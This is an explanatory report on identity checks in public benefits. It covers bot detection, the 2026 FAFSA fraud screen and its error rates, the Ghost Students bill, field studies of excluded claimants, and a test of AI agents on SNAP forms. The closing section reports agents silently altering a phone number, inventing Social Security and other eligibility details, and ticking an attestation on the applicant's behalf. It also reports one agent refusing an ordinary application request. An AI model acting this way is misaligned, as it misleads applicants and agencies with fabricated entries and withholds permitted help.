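Detecting automation can still protect a website from more traffic than it can handle, and it suits the British driving-test system. It could also help an agency decide which applications to examine more closely, as long as the agency keeps checking how many of the flagged ones are fraudulent.

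#### Looking for one machine behind many names

The same data can also help an agency find fraud rings, which need to reuse their equipment. If 200 applications in different names come from one computer, the agency has a reason to investigate, whether a person or a program typed them. FinCEN similarly told banks to look for groups of accounts opened from the same device.

Agents also make matching browser fingerprints less reliable as evidence that one person is behind many applications. In the FP-Agent study, 56 students produced 57 different fingerprints, but nearly 97% of the 1,000 visits by Manus had the same one, presumably because the company runs it on near-identical machines. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and the same screen size in both Fayolle and colleagues' study and Wang and colleagues' study. Two hundred honest students using such an agent could therefore look like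 one person applying under 200 names. An agency would need other links between the applications, such as a shared bank account, before it could reasonably call them a fraud ring.

### Tests that admit only agents

Some researchers have reversed the CAPTCHA, asking visitors to prove that they are AI agents so that a service built for agents can keep out simple scripts or people. The ACAPTCHA test gives the visitor up to three linked passages to read and allows 15 seconds to answer a question on each. In 20 trial sessions, one agent took a median of 7.1 seconds per answer, though wrong answers ended some sessions early. Xu and colleagues did not test people, but estimated from research on reading speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds per passage. The October test by Xu and Li has no such time limit and is meant to exclude simple scripts. Eight language models answered 96.5% of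 its questions correctly, against 21% and 4% for two scripts. Either test might suit a separate entry point for agents, but on an ordinary benefits form the timed one would shut out everyone who applied without software. Passing shows that a language model took part, but Xu and Li acknowledge that a malicious agent can pass as well. Passing also does not show whether there is a real person behind the agent, whether she is entitled to the money, or whether she asked the agent to apply.

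## The federal student aid screen: a deployed check and its errors

On 26 April 2026, the Department of Education began screening every new FAFSA for identity fraud as the student fills it in. The screen checks real applicants, who can lose aid if it makes a mistake, whereas the laboratory tests and website experiments used volunteers.

The 2026 screen took over much of the checking required by a more demanding 2025 rule. In February 2025, the U.S. Department of Education resumed flagging applicants it suspected of using another person's identity, according to Federal Student Aid's *Update on Identity Verification and Reminder of Institutional Requirements for Reporting Fraud* (2025). That June it announced a wider check, which it later described as requiring colleges to verify the identity of each newly enrolled student. Students could show identification at the aid office or on a video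 call. The department presents the screen as a way to spare colleges the most burdensome part of this work.

### Four risk levels

The screen runs when the student reaches the end of her part of the form, and it draws on everything she entered there. Keller (2026), in *FAFSA Fraud Detection Details Released*, says it also uses data from the moment she opened her account. The department's notices don't name the financial services firm that supplies the technology or list the signs that raise an applicant's risk. A published list would help fraud rings, but without one, outsiders can't judge whether the signs are fair to honest students.

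Federal Student Aid sorts applicants into four levels:

| Risk level | What the applicant must do | What happens to her form |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing | It goes through |
| Moderate | Nothing at this stage | It goes through, with a warning to her colleges |
| High | Show an identity document and take a picture on camera | It goes through if she passes; the department rejects it if she fails or doesn't finish |
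| Highest | Contact her college, because she gets no camera check | The department rejects it |

The department added the moderate-risk warning because college aid officers asked for more information. It encourages colleges to check students with this warning but doesn't require it. The process may take these students longer than high-risk students, who can clear themselves on their phones in a few minutes. Moderate-risk students don't have that option, and their college may ask them to come in.

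An applicant at the highest level receives the message "We have detected fraudulent activity on your FAFSA form." The department doesn't explain why she can't try the camera check. It may not want to give a ring with good forgeries another chance. But someone whose identity a thief has already used, like Murat Mayor, might also look very suspicious when he applies in his own name, and he would have no quick way to prove who he is.

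### The camera check

A high-risk applicant has to use a phone or tablet, even if her laptop has a camera. If she started on a computer, she scans a code with a phone and continues there without logging in again. She shows one government document, such as a driver's licence, passport, tribal identification card or permanent resident card, and takes a live picture. The software warns her if either image is unreadable, so she can try again.

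A student has to finish the identity check in one sitting, though the department allows a short time to fetch a document from nearby. If she fills in the form at school and her passport is at home, she will probably fail for that reason alone. She can still submit the form, but the department will reject it until a college confirms her identity.

The check applies to students but not their parents, and Federal Student Aid allows no exemptions. Students at foreign colleges have to complete it, although they are exempt from ordinary verification. Prisoners also have to complete it if the screen flags them. A prisoner without access to a phone has to wait for the college to resolve the flag.

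If a technical fault stops the screen from working, the department processes the form anyway and adds a note for the colleges, which don't have to act on it. The applicant is screened again only if she later submits a correction. During an outage, then, the department lets fraudulent applications through rather than delay honest students, though it does delay an honest student who can't find her passport in time.

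### Repair through a college

Colleges could clear rejected applicants from 3 May, a week after the screen started. A rejected student contacts the aid office and proves her identity in person or by video call. An aid officer then enters an override, and the department reprocesses the form and sends the new result to every college listed on it.

Another college may rely on that decision or make her prove her identity again. The department acknowledges that one college could clear a student and another could then fail her, though it expects this to be uncommon. A college that tries to verify a student and can't has a separate code to record that, according to Oracle's *Support of ED April ISIR Comment Code Updates for 2026-27*, a note for colleges that use its software. Neither the department's main notice nor its Q&A sets a deadline for a college to respond.

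This route matters for honest students, but fraudsters can use it too. A video call depends on a staff member noticing a false document or a fake face. An override also depends on the staff member being honest, and FinCEN has warned that some college employees join these schemes.

The department couldn't offer a camera check to people who had applied for 2026–27 before the screen existed, so it ran their forms through the new software and selected about 300,000 applicants for their colleges to check. Although the concern was identity, the department put them in a verification group that also covers financial information, which it attributes to a technical limitation of its systems. Colleges don't have to verify income that came directly from the tax authority, but a student who entered her own figures could have to document her income because the software flagged her identity as doubtful.

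### Who pays for a mistake

If a college pays aid to a fraudster, it has to return the money to the government, even if the screen gave a low-risk result or the fraudster completed a camera check. The department's reasoning is that it advances the money because the college has vouched that each student is eligible.

A college can't refuse everyone the screen flags. If an enrolled or admitted student asks for help with a rejected form, the college must work with her to confirm her identity and, if she succeeds, continue processing her aid. The department also forbids a policy of not processing aid for moderate-risk students.

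These rules still give a college a strong reason to check more people than the department does. Suppose one moderate-risk applicant in 20 is a thief who would take $5,000. If the college pays all 20 without checking, it loses an average of $250 per applicant. A video call with each would probably cost less than that in staff time, so the college would save money by calling all 20, even though 19 are honest. If one of those 19 misses the call and gives up, the college loses her tuition but bears none of the other harm.

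Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026) recommends that colleges "use account holds aggressively" and describes some that already do. At Macomb Community College in Michigan, a hold can stop a student from registering for classes as well as receiving aid. The University of Maryland Global Campus may ask for a photo identity document, a live selfie, a notarised form, proof of address, a birth certificate and a signed Social Security card. A student who has left home after a family dispute might have only one or two of these.

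A college has no duty to help a flagged applicant it has neither admitted nor enrolled, or even to answer her. Some colleges now verify identity as part of the admission application, so they can turn away an applicant they find suspicious before the federal rule protects her. Open-enrolment colleges have less opportunity to do this as long as they admit nearly everyone promptly, but they also face the most pressure from ghost students.

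Some of the other recommended practices burden honest applicants less. The College of Eastern Idaho, for example, confirms attendance during the first ten days before it releases aid that wasn't ready for the first payment. Nevada State University searches for signs of fraud before it sends refunds. These checks can also catch people who lend their own identities to a ring and would pass a camera check. A ring can get past an attendance check by doing some coursework, but each refund then takes more work.

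### How many flagged applicants are genuine

Even an accurate screen can flag many honest people if fraud is rare. The department hasn't published the screen's error rates, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose 10 million people apply, 3% of the applications are fraudulent, and the screen catches 90% of the fraudulent applications but also flags 2% of the genuine applicants.

The screen flags 270,000 of the 300,000 fraudulent applications and 194,000 of the 9.7 million genuine ones. Genuine applications make up 42% of the 464,000 it flags, even though it clears 98% of all genuine applications.

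The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The second and third rows below each change one of them:

| Assumptions | Frauds flagged | Genuine applicants flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% fraud, 2% of genuine applicants flagged | 270,000 | 194,000 | 42% |
| 3% fraud, 0.35% of genuine applicants flagged | 270,000 | 34,000 | 11% |
| 1% fraud, 2% of genuine applicants flagged | 90,000 | 198,000 | 69% |

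The 0.35% in the second row is based on a remark by Aaron Lemon-Strauss, the executive director of the FAFSA program. *Education Department Launches New FAFSA Fraud Prevention Tool* (2026), published by NASFAA, the association of college aid administrators, reports him as saying that if a couple of hundred people filled in the form at a school event, most likely none of them would face the camera check. If the screen flagged 2% of honest people, it would flag about four in a group of 200, and the chance of flagging none would be about 2%. The rate has to be below about 0.35% for it to be more likely than not that none are flagged.

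Lemon-Strauss was reassuring families, not reporting a measurement, and students at such an event may be easier to screen than a 40-year-old returning to college alone. But if he was right about applicants in general, the screen is much better than assumed in the first row.

If the screen works, fraud rings may learn that it stops them and apply less often. A larger share of the flags would then fall on honest students, as the third row shows.

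### Are nearly all rejections fraudulent?

Before the launch, the department said it suspected that the "vast majority" of rejected applications would be fraudulent. Keller, who works for a network of college-access groups that supports the screen, reports that a test found the same about flagged forms. She doesn't say how large the test was or how the department determined which forms were fraudulent.

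Flagged applicants aren't necessarily rejected, so the department could be right about rejections even if many flags are wrong. Suppose that everyone flagged in the first row of the table gets the camera check, all the thieves fail it and 90% of the genuine applicants pass. The best product in the GSA study of volunteers on their own phones had about that pass rate. The department would then reject 270,000 frauds and 19,400 genuine applicants, so 93% of its rejections would be correct. If only half of the genuine applicants passed, it would reject 97,000 of them, and 74% of its rejections would be correct.

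Aid administrators wanted to know how many students they would still have to verify. Melanie Storey, NASFAA's president, asked Lemon-Strauss for a number on the association's podcast, and he said he couldn't give one yet. Storey and others also pointed out that a college can't tell whether a rejected record belongs to a fraudster or to an eligible student who couldn't complete the check.

The department tells colleges to act on a rejected form only if the student gets in touch. A thief is unlikely to do so, but so is an honest student who takes the rejection as final, doesn't understand it or decides to look for work instead. Their records look the same, so if the department counts every unanswered rejection as fraud, each honest student who gives up makes the screen look more accurate.

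Most recorded outcomes have both an innocent explanation and a guilty one:

| Recorded outcome | A genuine student who... | A fraudster who... |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the camera check | was wrongly under suspicion | lends his own identity to a ring, or has a good forgery |
| Started or skipped the check but didn't finish | had no document or phone at hand | abandoned the stolen name |
| Finished the check and failed | has a worn licence or an old photograph | couldn't match the victim's face |
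| Cleared by a college | persisted until she reached the aid office | deceived or bribed a member of staff |

#### What the department has published since

The department mostly reports its public results in dollars. Representative Burgess Owens told the House that the screen had blocked $60 million in its first two weeks, according to the Congressional Record (2026). By 10 June the total was more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *U.S. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon Issues Statement*. Later that month, The College Fix ran the headline *Trump admin caught $150 million in fraudulent student loans in past months* (2026).

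These totals don't show how many people the screen stopped. A total of $150 million could represent 75,000 applications worth $2,000 each or 15,000 worth $10,000 each. The 300,000 earlier applications are the only large count the department appears to have released, and it hasn't reported how many of those were fraudulent. It also doesn't appear to have published how many people the live screen has flagged, how many completed the camera check or how many were later cleared by colleges.

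The department should be able to produce those counts, because each outcome has its own code. The number of overrides would give a rough minimum for wrongful rejections, but it would leave out honest students who never asked for help. To estimate how many there are, the department could take a random sample of rejected applications and write to the people named on them, using addresses from independent records, to ask whether they had applied. Some would not reply, but even a few hundred answers would be better evidence than the present totals.

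The screen has also had technical problems. NASFAA reported that the department had to run some applications again (*ED Reprocesses FAFSA Transactions Due to Fraud Evaluation Issue*), and it reported further reprocessing (*ED Announces ISIR Reprocessing Related to FAFSA Fraud Detection Process*). Some of the original results may therefore have been wrong for reasons unrelated to the applicants.

### A student who uses an AI agent

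The department's notices on the screen do not forbid an honest student from using an AI agent to fill in the form, but they also do not explain how the screen would treat the agent. The department's launch announcement mentions "AI bots" only alongside fraud rings and ghost students. Keller writes that the camera check will stop bots as well as people who misrepresent themselves.

Whether using an agent raises a student's risk rating depends on what the screen checks, which the department keeps secret. If it checks only her name, address and other details, the agent shouldn't matter, but if it also checks typing rhythm or the browser, the agent could make her look like part of a fraud ring. The department says moderate-risk cases involve "abnormal activity", which could mean behaviour on the page but could equally mean several applications from one address.

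In principle, an agent could fill in the form on a computer, and the student could scan the code and show her own face and licence. The single-sitting requirement makes this difficult. A student might give her agent the job before leaving for work, and the agent might reach the camera check an hour later. If the session expires before she sees the request on her phone, the department will reject her form as incomplete. A fraud ring with someone waiting to show a forged licence would be able to respond in time.

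If the department gave applicants a day to finish the check, it would help these students and those who had left a document at home. It would also give a fraud ring more time to prepare a forgery, but a ring that files hundreds of applications already knows what the check involves and can prepare in advance.

### The No Aid for Ghost Students Act

The current department chose to build the screen, and a later one could switch it off. The No Aid for Ghost Students Act, which Owens introduced in the House, would require screening by law. The department would have to assess each FAFSA for "reasonable suspicion of identity fraud" and notify both the applicant and her colleges if it found any. Colleges couldn't pay her until they had confirmed her identity in person, by live video, through a process that meets NIST's IAL2 standard, or by another department-approved method that is at least as strong,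 and they would have to keep a record.

The bill allows the department to use its existing system. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 7892, No Aid for Ghost Students Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost of carrying it out at less than $500,000, partly because the department had already planned much of the work. But the bill would add enforcement by moving colleges that repeatedly paid flagged students up the list for federal review, unless they could show they had followed the verification rules. Following the rules wouldn't excuse a college from returning money it had paid to a fraudster.

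The bill's supporters argue mainly that the safeguards need to outlast this administration. Owens and Tim Walberg, who chairs the House education committee, blame the Biden administration for dropping earlier checks and cite the department's figures for fraud prevented. Kevin Kiley of California said identity rules the department introduced at his and other members' request had "largely solved the problem" in his state's community colleges. Supporters also point out that the bill requires a yearly evaluation and a report to Congress on any substantial change.

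Bobby Scott, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress was making a system permanent before anyone had shown that it worked. He had good reason to object, since the first evaluation wouldn't be due until October 2027 and the bill doesn't explicitly require that evaluation to count honest students who lose aid. He and the American Federation of Teachers also fear that an administration could use the review power against colleges or states it dislikes. Walberg answered that the bill doesn't single anyone out and that colleges would have a chance to show they had complied.

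Much of that dispute is over the meaning of "reasonable suspicion", which the bill doesn't define, although Democrats on the committee asked for a definition. The department could apply the phrase only to high-risk and highest-risk applicants, or extend it to moderate-risk applicants, whose aid colleges may now pay without any check. It could also count the use of an AI agent as an indicator of fraud, since the bill lets it choose the indicators. In an article Scott put into the record, the Alliance for Higher Education and the Hope Center argue that officials should need credible grounds they can state, not a hunch.

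Christian Menefee of Texas objected that a flagged student would have no timeline, no appeal and no accuracy standard. These seem to be the easiest faults in the bill to fix, because Congress could set a deadline for colleges and require the department to publish error rates without weakening the screen. Menefee also said that study after study had found more false alarms for Black and Hispanic users. The evidence is more mixed than that, since only one of the five products in the GSA study showed a detectable gap for Black volunteers. Walberg's reply that there was no evidence of the FAFSA screen unfairly picking out any group is weak because the department hasn't published results by group for outsiders to examine.

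The Institute for College Access and Success, whose article Scott also entered, said that a demand for identification can frighten former prisoners, young people who grew up in foster care and students from families with mixed immigration status. Better software wouldn't fix this problem. The institute wants clear explanations in several languages and more money for aid offices.

The education committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 3 in March, and the House passed it by 249 to 172 in June, according to *House Passes No Aid for Ghost Students Act* (Carrasco). Ashley Moody of Florida introduced a companion bill in the Senate. Amendment's bill-tracking page, *No Aid for Ghost Students Act of 2026* (2026), listed a committee hearing for 24 September. Congress was still considering the legislation at the end of November, according to *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026).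 The House version's start date of 1 October 2026 has passed, and the bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Whether or not the bill passes, the screen will keep running unless the department stops it.

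## Field studies of eligible people shut out by identity checks

An agency can count the applicants it rejects, but it has no list of the eligible people who gave up. To find them, somebody has to ask people who are entitled to a benefit what they received. Researchers did this on a large scale in the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand when the state government began requiring fingerprints for subsidised food. The American evidence is thinner and comes mostly from payment records, leaked documents and interviews.

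### Fingerprints for food rations in Jharkhand

India's largest social protection program, the Public Distribution System, sells cheap grain to poor households through licensed local shops. A shopkeeper can hand over less than a household's full ration and sell the rest on the open market. Economists call the gap between what the government sends and what households receive "leakage".

Jharkhand equipped its ration shops with machines that compared a customer's fingerprint with the record under her Aadhaar number, India's national biometric identity number. Any member of a household could collect the ration, but only if the household had already linked that person's number to its ration card.

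Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the introduction of identity-checking machines through a randomised trial in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. They randomly chose 87 of 132 sub-districts to get the machines first, while the other 45 continued without them. They surveyed households about what the households had received and compared the answers with official records of the grain sent to the shops.

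The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce leakage. The average household received about as much food as before and spent slightly more time and money to get it. But about 23% of households had not linked anyone's Aadhaar number to their ration card before the trial, and these households received about 10% less food. They lost it because of unfinished paperwork, which does not show whether they were entitled to the food.

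A likely reason for the lack of savings is that a fingerprint shows who came to the shop but not how much grain the shopkeeper handed over. The check would stop someone from collecting rations for an invented household, but it does little to stop a shopkeeper from giving a real customer four kilos and recording five.

In July 2017 the state began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shopkeeper should still have in stock, and it reduced the next delivery accordingly. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount households received. Shopkeepers who had already sold the grain they were supposed to have in stock had less to hand out, and their customers bore part of the shortage.

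Over the course of the reforms, 1.5 million to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point, some of them perhaps for only a month. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute most of the harm to how the state managed the transition. Jharkhand could, for instance, have helped every household link a number before making fingerprints compulsory.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors argued that summaries of the study wrongly gave the impression of experimental evidence that fingerprint checks had reduced leakage. They were right that the randomised comparison provided no such evidence. Leakage fell when deliveries changed, but that change also reached the comparison areas, so the evidence that it reduced leakage rests on timing. An agency that bought the machines but ignored their records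 could expect to shut people out without saving any money.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar had earlier found a better outcome in another Indian state, Andhra Pradesh. *Building State Capacity* reports on a trial there, covering 158 sub-districts and 19 million people, in which the state introduced biometric smartcards for public-works wages and pensions. Payments became faster, more predictable and less corrupt, without any loss of access. The state kept paying people who had no card, which probably explains much of the difference.

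#### What an American agency can take from the trial

The Jharkhand percentages don't transfer to the United States. Households there scanned a finger each time they collected food, which is authentication, while an American applicant usually goes through identity proofing once. Shopkeepers were the main thieves in Jharkhand, and unemployment insurance has no similar intermediary. The trial also can't show how much a check would save a program attacked by foreign rings filing thousands of claims under stolen names, because Jharkhand faced no such attack. Finally, the United States has no national biometric number that an agency could ask people to link in advance.

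The trial does show that an identity check can shut out entitled people without catching any thieves if it targets a type of fraud that isn't the main problem. Because most households in the first phase lost little, an evaluation that reported only the average would have hidden the tenth that unlinked households lost.

An American agency could copy the method. Agencies often introduce a new check in some offices before others, so they could choose the first offices by lottery and survey eligible people at both the early and later offices.

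### Unemployment claims after states added proofing

The strongest American evidence in favour of identity checks comes from a study of debit card transactions. In *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market*, Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2024) examined 35 million transactions on about 84,000 cards that had each received at least $1,000 in unemployment benefits. They had no list of proven frauds, so they used software to group the cards by behaviour. They labelled a card suspicious if it received unusually large benefits and its holder withdrew an unusually large share in cash.

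Khetan and colleagues studied 41 states, 23 of which began verifying claimants' identities between September 2020 and June 2021, generally through outside companies. They compared payments before and after the change with payments in states that hadn't begun verifying. Payments to suspicious cards fell by 27%, and the number of such cards receiving benefits fell by 20%. Payments to ordinary cards didn't fall by a statistically significant amount.

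This is good evidence that the checks stopped some fraud and didn't shut out honest claimants on a huge scale. If they had shut out that many, the number of ordinary cards receiving benefits should have dropped. The study is less informative about smaller losses, because it leaves out anyone who received less than $1,000, and a claimant who waited two months and then got all her back pay would hardly affect the totals.

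Some of the suspicious cards may also have belonged to honest people. Khetan and colleagues note that people who receive benefits on prepaid cards tend to have lower incomes and are more likely to lack a bank account. A laid-off worker who pays her rent in cash might withdraw her benefits the day they arrive, as a thief would. If the new checks stopped her payments, that would count as a success in the study.

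#### California and Arizona

At the end of 2020, California suspended payment on about 1.4 million benefit claims it had already been paying, according to CBS News. The state first gave claimants 10 days to prove their identities, then extended the deadline to 30 days, ABC7 reported.

The state told 1.1 million of these people to verify online. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives the results as of mid-February 2021:

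| Outcome | Claimants |
|---|---|
| Verified their identity | About 409,000 |
| Never opened the email | About 454,000 |
| Started but hadn't finished | 10,000 |
| Gave up or couldn't verify | 71,000 |

At least 37% of the people the state told to verify online were probably genuine, unless many thieves passed the check. The largest group is the hardest to interpret because it may include both thieves who abandoned the email address they used for the claim and honest claimants who missed the message or took it for a scam.

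The 71,000 will include people like Tarri O'Donnell of Novato, at least for a time. She uploaded her passport and driver's licence and scanned her face, but the system couldn't verify her. It then gave a wait time of four hours and 53 minutes for a video interview and disconnected her, according to ABC30's *EDD won't verify North Bay woman's identity*.

Arizona received 75,041 new unemployment claims in the week of 6 February 2021, when it added identity verification, and 2,759 the following week, Axios reported. Most of the missing claims were probably fraudulent, since honest applicants who struggled with the check can hardly account for a 96% fall. The count doesn't show how many of the missing claims came from eligible people, but if only 1% did, the check stopped or delayed more than 700 of them in one week.

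Arizona had earlier extended the check to people already claiming Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, and continuing claims fell from 268,556 to 85,174 in a week. Some of the roughly 183,000 people no longer counted may have verified later, because a week is a short time to find a passport and reach a video agent.

### Social Security's check on telephone claims

In spring 2025 the Social Security Administration added a fraud check to benefit claims made by telephone. Software looked for unusual patterns in the claimant's account, and anyone it flagged had to prove their identity in person (Social Security Administration, 2025). The agency introduced the check while White House officials were making false and misleading claims about the amount of telephone fraud.

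A fraud check at the Social Security Administration flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 telephone claims, and only two had a high probability of being fraudulent, according to an internal document described in Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025). The agency held claims for three days to run the check, which the document says slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. If the agency held all 110,000 claims, the delays added up to about 330,000 days.

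Announcing the check may have deterred some thieves, so more than two might have tried without it. Leland Dudek, who had recently led the agency, replied that it had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days. But his figure covered online and phone transactions involving direct deposit, including requests to change the bank account that receives a benefit. Redirecting an existing pension is a different fraud from filing a false claim.

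It is also unclear how many of the 20,000 were frauds. An agency spokesperson said that up to 72% of people whose direct-deposit transactions were flagged didn't resubmit them, and called this a strong sign that many weren't legitimate. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) points out that some may have been real people who gave up. The same uncertainty arises when a student rejected by the federal student aid screen never contacts her college.

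In May 2025, the agency dropped the three-day hold, which had delayed everyone. It continued to flag suspicious claims, which inconveniences only the people the software picks out.

### Where states put the check

An agency can ask applicants to prove their identity before they open the form, while they fill it in or after they submit it. Of the 162 state applications in the Digital Benefits Network's *Account Creation and Identity Proofing in Online Public Benefits Applications* (2024), 42 required identity proofing, up from 37 a year earlier. Proofing came before the form in 21 of the 42 and during it in 11. Another 19 made proofing optional, so applicants could skip it or continue if it failed.

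For unemployment insurance alone, 31 agencies required identity proofing. The Digital Benefits Network's *Account Creation and Identity Proofing in Online UI Applications* (2024) found that 14 required it before the application form, seven during it and nine after it. The researchers relied on public information and didn't file claims, so they couldn't see whether people who failed the check could still go on to the form.

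Under Labor Department guidance, states have to accept an unemployment application before they check identity, Route Fifty (2023) reported. A claimant who is refused after applying can appeal the decision, but if she never reaches the form, there is no decision to appeal.

Early proofing also distorts the figures that an agency uses to judge its own form. Suppose 1,000 eligible people set out to apply, 15% can't pass the identity check, and 10% of those who get to work on the form give up for other reasons:

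| | Check before the form | Check at the start of the form | Check after submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recorded as starting | 850 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications submitted | 765 | 765 | 900 |
| Recorded abandonment | 10% | 23.5% | 10% |
| People who failed the check and whom the agency can contact | None | Up to 150 | 135 |

In every column, 765 people get through. The first agency reports a much lower abandonment rate than the second only because its system never recorded the people it stopped. The third agency has the same low rate as the first, but it has the names of 135 people it stopped and can write to them.

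No version of the form records people who didn't try because a neighbour told them the face scan never works. To count them, an agency would have to survey eligible households, as the researchers did in Jharkhand.

### Why genuine people fail

The best descriptions of these failures come from the Digital Benefits Network's *Digital Doorways to Public Benefits* (2025). It draws on interviews with 29 beneficiaries in Arizona, Massachusetts and New York and with four people who help applicants, such as librarians and legal aid staff. The interviews show how checks go wrong but not how often. The sample probably understates the problem, because the researchers found many participants online and interviewed everyone in English.

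People with thin credit files often can't get past knowledge questions. This affects food assistance and Medicaid applicants more than unemployment applicants, because only seven unemployment agencies still used these questions in 2024, while the questions were the main method in the other programs that asked for identity proofing. A long history can also be a problem, as it was for "Marlene", an older woman in New York who had moved so often that she sometimes couldn't remember where she had lived.

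After a name change, a person may have records under two names, each correct when it was made. A woman who marries may have her new name on her licence and her old one at the credit bureau, and software that compares the two reports a mismatch. When "Lauren" changed her name, a staff member called her and compared her face with her identity document. She preferred this to uploading a picture because she knew somebody was dealing with it.

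Many checks depend on a smartphone with a data plan and a working camera. "Belle", in Arizona, had two phones, but the one with service had a broken rear camera. "Chris" had at times been unable to pay his phone bill, so he couldn't receive the code he needed to recover his email, and without his email he couldn't get into his benefits account.

Disability can make almost any step harder. A blind applicant may be unable to line up her face or her licence in the camera frame, and many online forms don't work with screen readers. People with memory problems forget passwords and the answers to security questions. The option of an office visit helps some of these applicants, but not those who can't easily leave home.

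People with no fixed address often lose several kinds of identity evidence at once. Thieves take their wallets and phones, and programs have no address to mail a code to. The Digital Benefits Network cites research on homeless adults in which 56% had changed phones and 55% had changed numbers within three months. A person who passed an identity check could well be locked out three months later.

Shared devices are more likely to cause trouble with fraud software than with the identity check itself. An agency that looks for many claims from one computer will also pick up legitimate claims from people who share a computer at a public library or in a crowded household. Sharing also makes accounts harder to secure, because someone who saves a password on a cousin's phone gives the cousin access to the account.

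Applicants with limited English may fail an identity check because they misunderstand an instruction, miss a deadline in a letter, or can't follow the agent on a video call. Translation varies between states and programs. Being sent from the agency's website to a private company's can also look like a scam to someone who can't read the explanation.

### Other ways through a check

Agencies have tried to help these people by offering other routes to benefits. They have published far more about how many people use these routes than about how many would otherwise have gone without benefits.

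#### Post offices

In July 2023 the Labor Department began offering states a public alternative to private identity companies, according to *ID Verification*, a guide from the workers' rights advocacy group NELP. Claimants can verify their identity online through Login.gov, the federal government's login service, or take their documents to a post office. The U.S. Department of Labor (2024) reported that the program had served more than 389,000 claimants in 14 states by August 2024. That total combines both routes, so it doesn't show how many people needed the post office. In Hawaii, the department had both services running within days of the August 2023 fires, which had destroyed many homes, and helped nearly 33,000 people.

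At the post office counter, a clerk scans the claimant's barcode and checks her documents, which takes about 90 seconds, according to USPS. Getting the barcode can be harder. Under the Login.gov version, the claimant must first open an account with an email address, set up a second login factor and pass some checks online, according to a U.S. Department of Labor advisory. Indiana also requires an email address and gives claimants seven days to make the visit, according to the state's *USPS ID Verification*. Claimants who miss the deadline may have to use the private online service instead. The post office therefore suits someone with a broken camera better than someone without a phone or email.

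A clerk with 90 seconds may miss a good forgery, and a person who lends his own identity to a fraud ring will pass the check. But the ring would have to send somebody to a counter for each claim, which costs much more than uploading 1,000 pictures.

#### Video calls

An agent on a video call can handle a worn licence or an unusual document that software rejects. Many states that use the company ID.me offer such calls, though some only after the automatic check has failed. Waits like O'Donnell's can result when a state sends a million people to the service at once. Video calls are also easier to abuse than in-person checks at a counter, because a fraudster can join from anywhere in the world.

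Since August 2025, California's employment department (EDD) has used its own website to match claimants' details against other data, according to its report *Strengthening security and access with smarter identity verification* (2026). Only people who need more review go to ID.me, and EDD staff decide the cases that neither tool can settle. This should spare most claimants from having to use a camera. People with thin or mismatched records still have to go through the harder steps, and they are often the least able to complete them.

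#### Vouching

NIST's guidelines allow a trusted person, such as a caseworker, to vouch for an applicant who lacks documents. This could help a homeless man whose shelter has known him for years. Nobody appears to have published results from a benefits program that tried vouching, so its error rates are unknown.

The trusted person may not be trustworthy. "Lily", who helps claimants in Massachusetts, described a client with a developmental disability who was due $6,000. His brother, who lived with him, changed the payment details on the Friday before the money was to arrive and stole it. A corrupt caseworker could do more damage by vouching for dozens of invented people. An agency could limit both kinds of fraud by recording who vouched for whom, capping how many people each person can vouch for, and notifying applicants whenever someone changes their bank account details.

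#### Paying while the check is pending

An agency can also keep paying a claimant while she proves her identity. Social Security took a step toward this when it dropped its hold, and the risk seems small in a program where two claims in 110,000 looked fraudulent.

California in early 2021 would have faced a much harder choice. For every claimant who had verified by mid-February, about 1.7 others had not. If the state had kept paying all 1.1 million, it would have kept at least 409,000 people from losing their income, but it would also have paid an unknown number of thieves. States have recovered less than a quarter of the pandemic overpayments they identified as fraudulent, so most of the money paid to thieves would have been lost.

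A time limit on provisional payments would reduce the loss. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance paid an average of $232 a week in its first months, so two weeks of payments at that rate would cost $464 for each false claim. That might be a reasonable price for keeping a genuine claimant fed while she waits for a video call, but a ring with 1,000 stolen identities could collect $464,000 before the payments stopped.

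## Trials and rules for agents that act for an applicant

Identity checks are only one place where people drop out of an application. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food assistance program, also requires applicants to report and document their income, rent and savings. States deny one in three applicants because they don't complete this process, rather than because they were found ineligible, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*. Some of them wouldn't have qualified, but an AI agent that could handle the paperwork might help many of the rest.

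### Propel's test on food assistance forms

Propel, which makes an app for people on SNAP, tested two consumer agents, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, on the online SNAP applications of California and Florida. *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, published in April 2026, describes the results. Propel's staff used new accounts with no stored information about the user. They invented an applicant, Jane Smith, who lived alone with no income, $5,000 in the bank and rent of $1,000 a month, and told the agents to fill in the form but not submit it.

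Claude and ChatGPT both found the right website and program and started the application. Claude refused the request "Apply for food stamps for me" but agreed to help fill in the form. Neither agent finished the application within an hour without help. Claude froze the Florida page while trying to use a drop-down menu, and ChatGPT kept clicking in the wrong place and getting stuck in loops.

The wrong entries are more worrying than the slowness:

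| Part of the form | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Phone number | The number supplied had one digit too many. Both agents cut off the last digit without asking, though Claude had noticed the mistake |
| Social Security number | Staff hadn't supplied one. ChatGPT wrote that the applicant didn't have one, and Claude that she had applied for one |
| Marital status | Claude contradicted itself, although the instructions said she was single |
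| Other missing details | Both agents usually guessed, even where the answer could affect eligibility |
| Statement of Understanding | Both agents ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read it |

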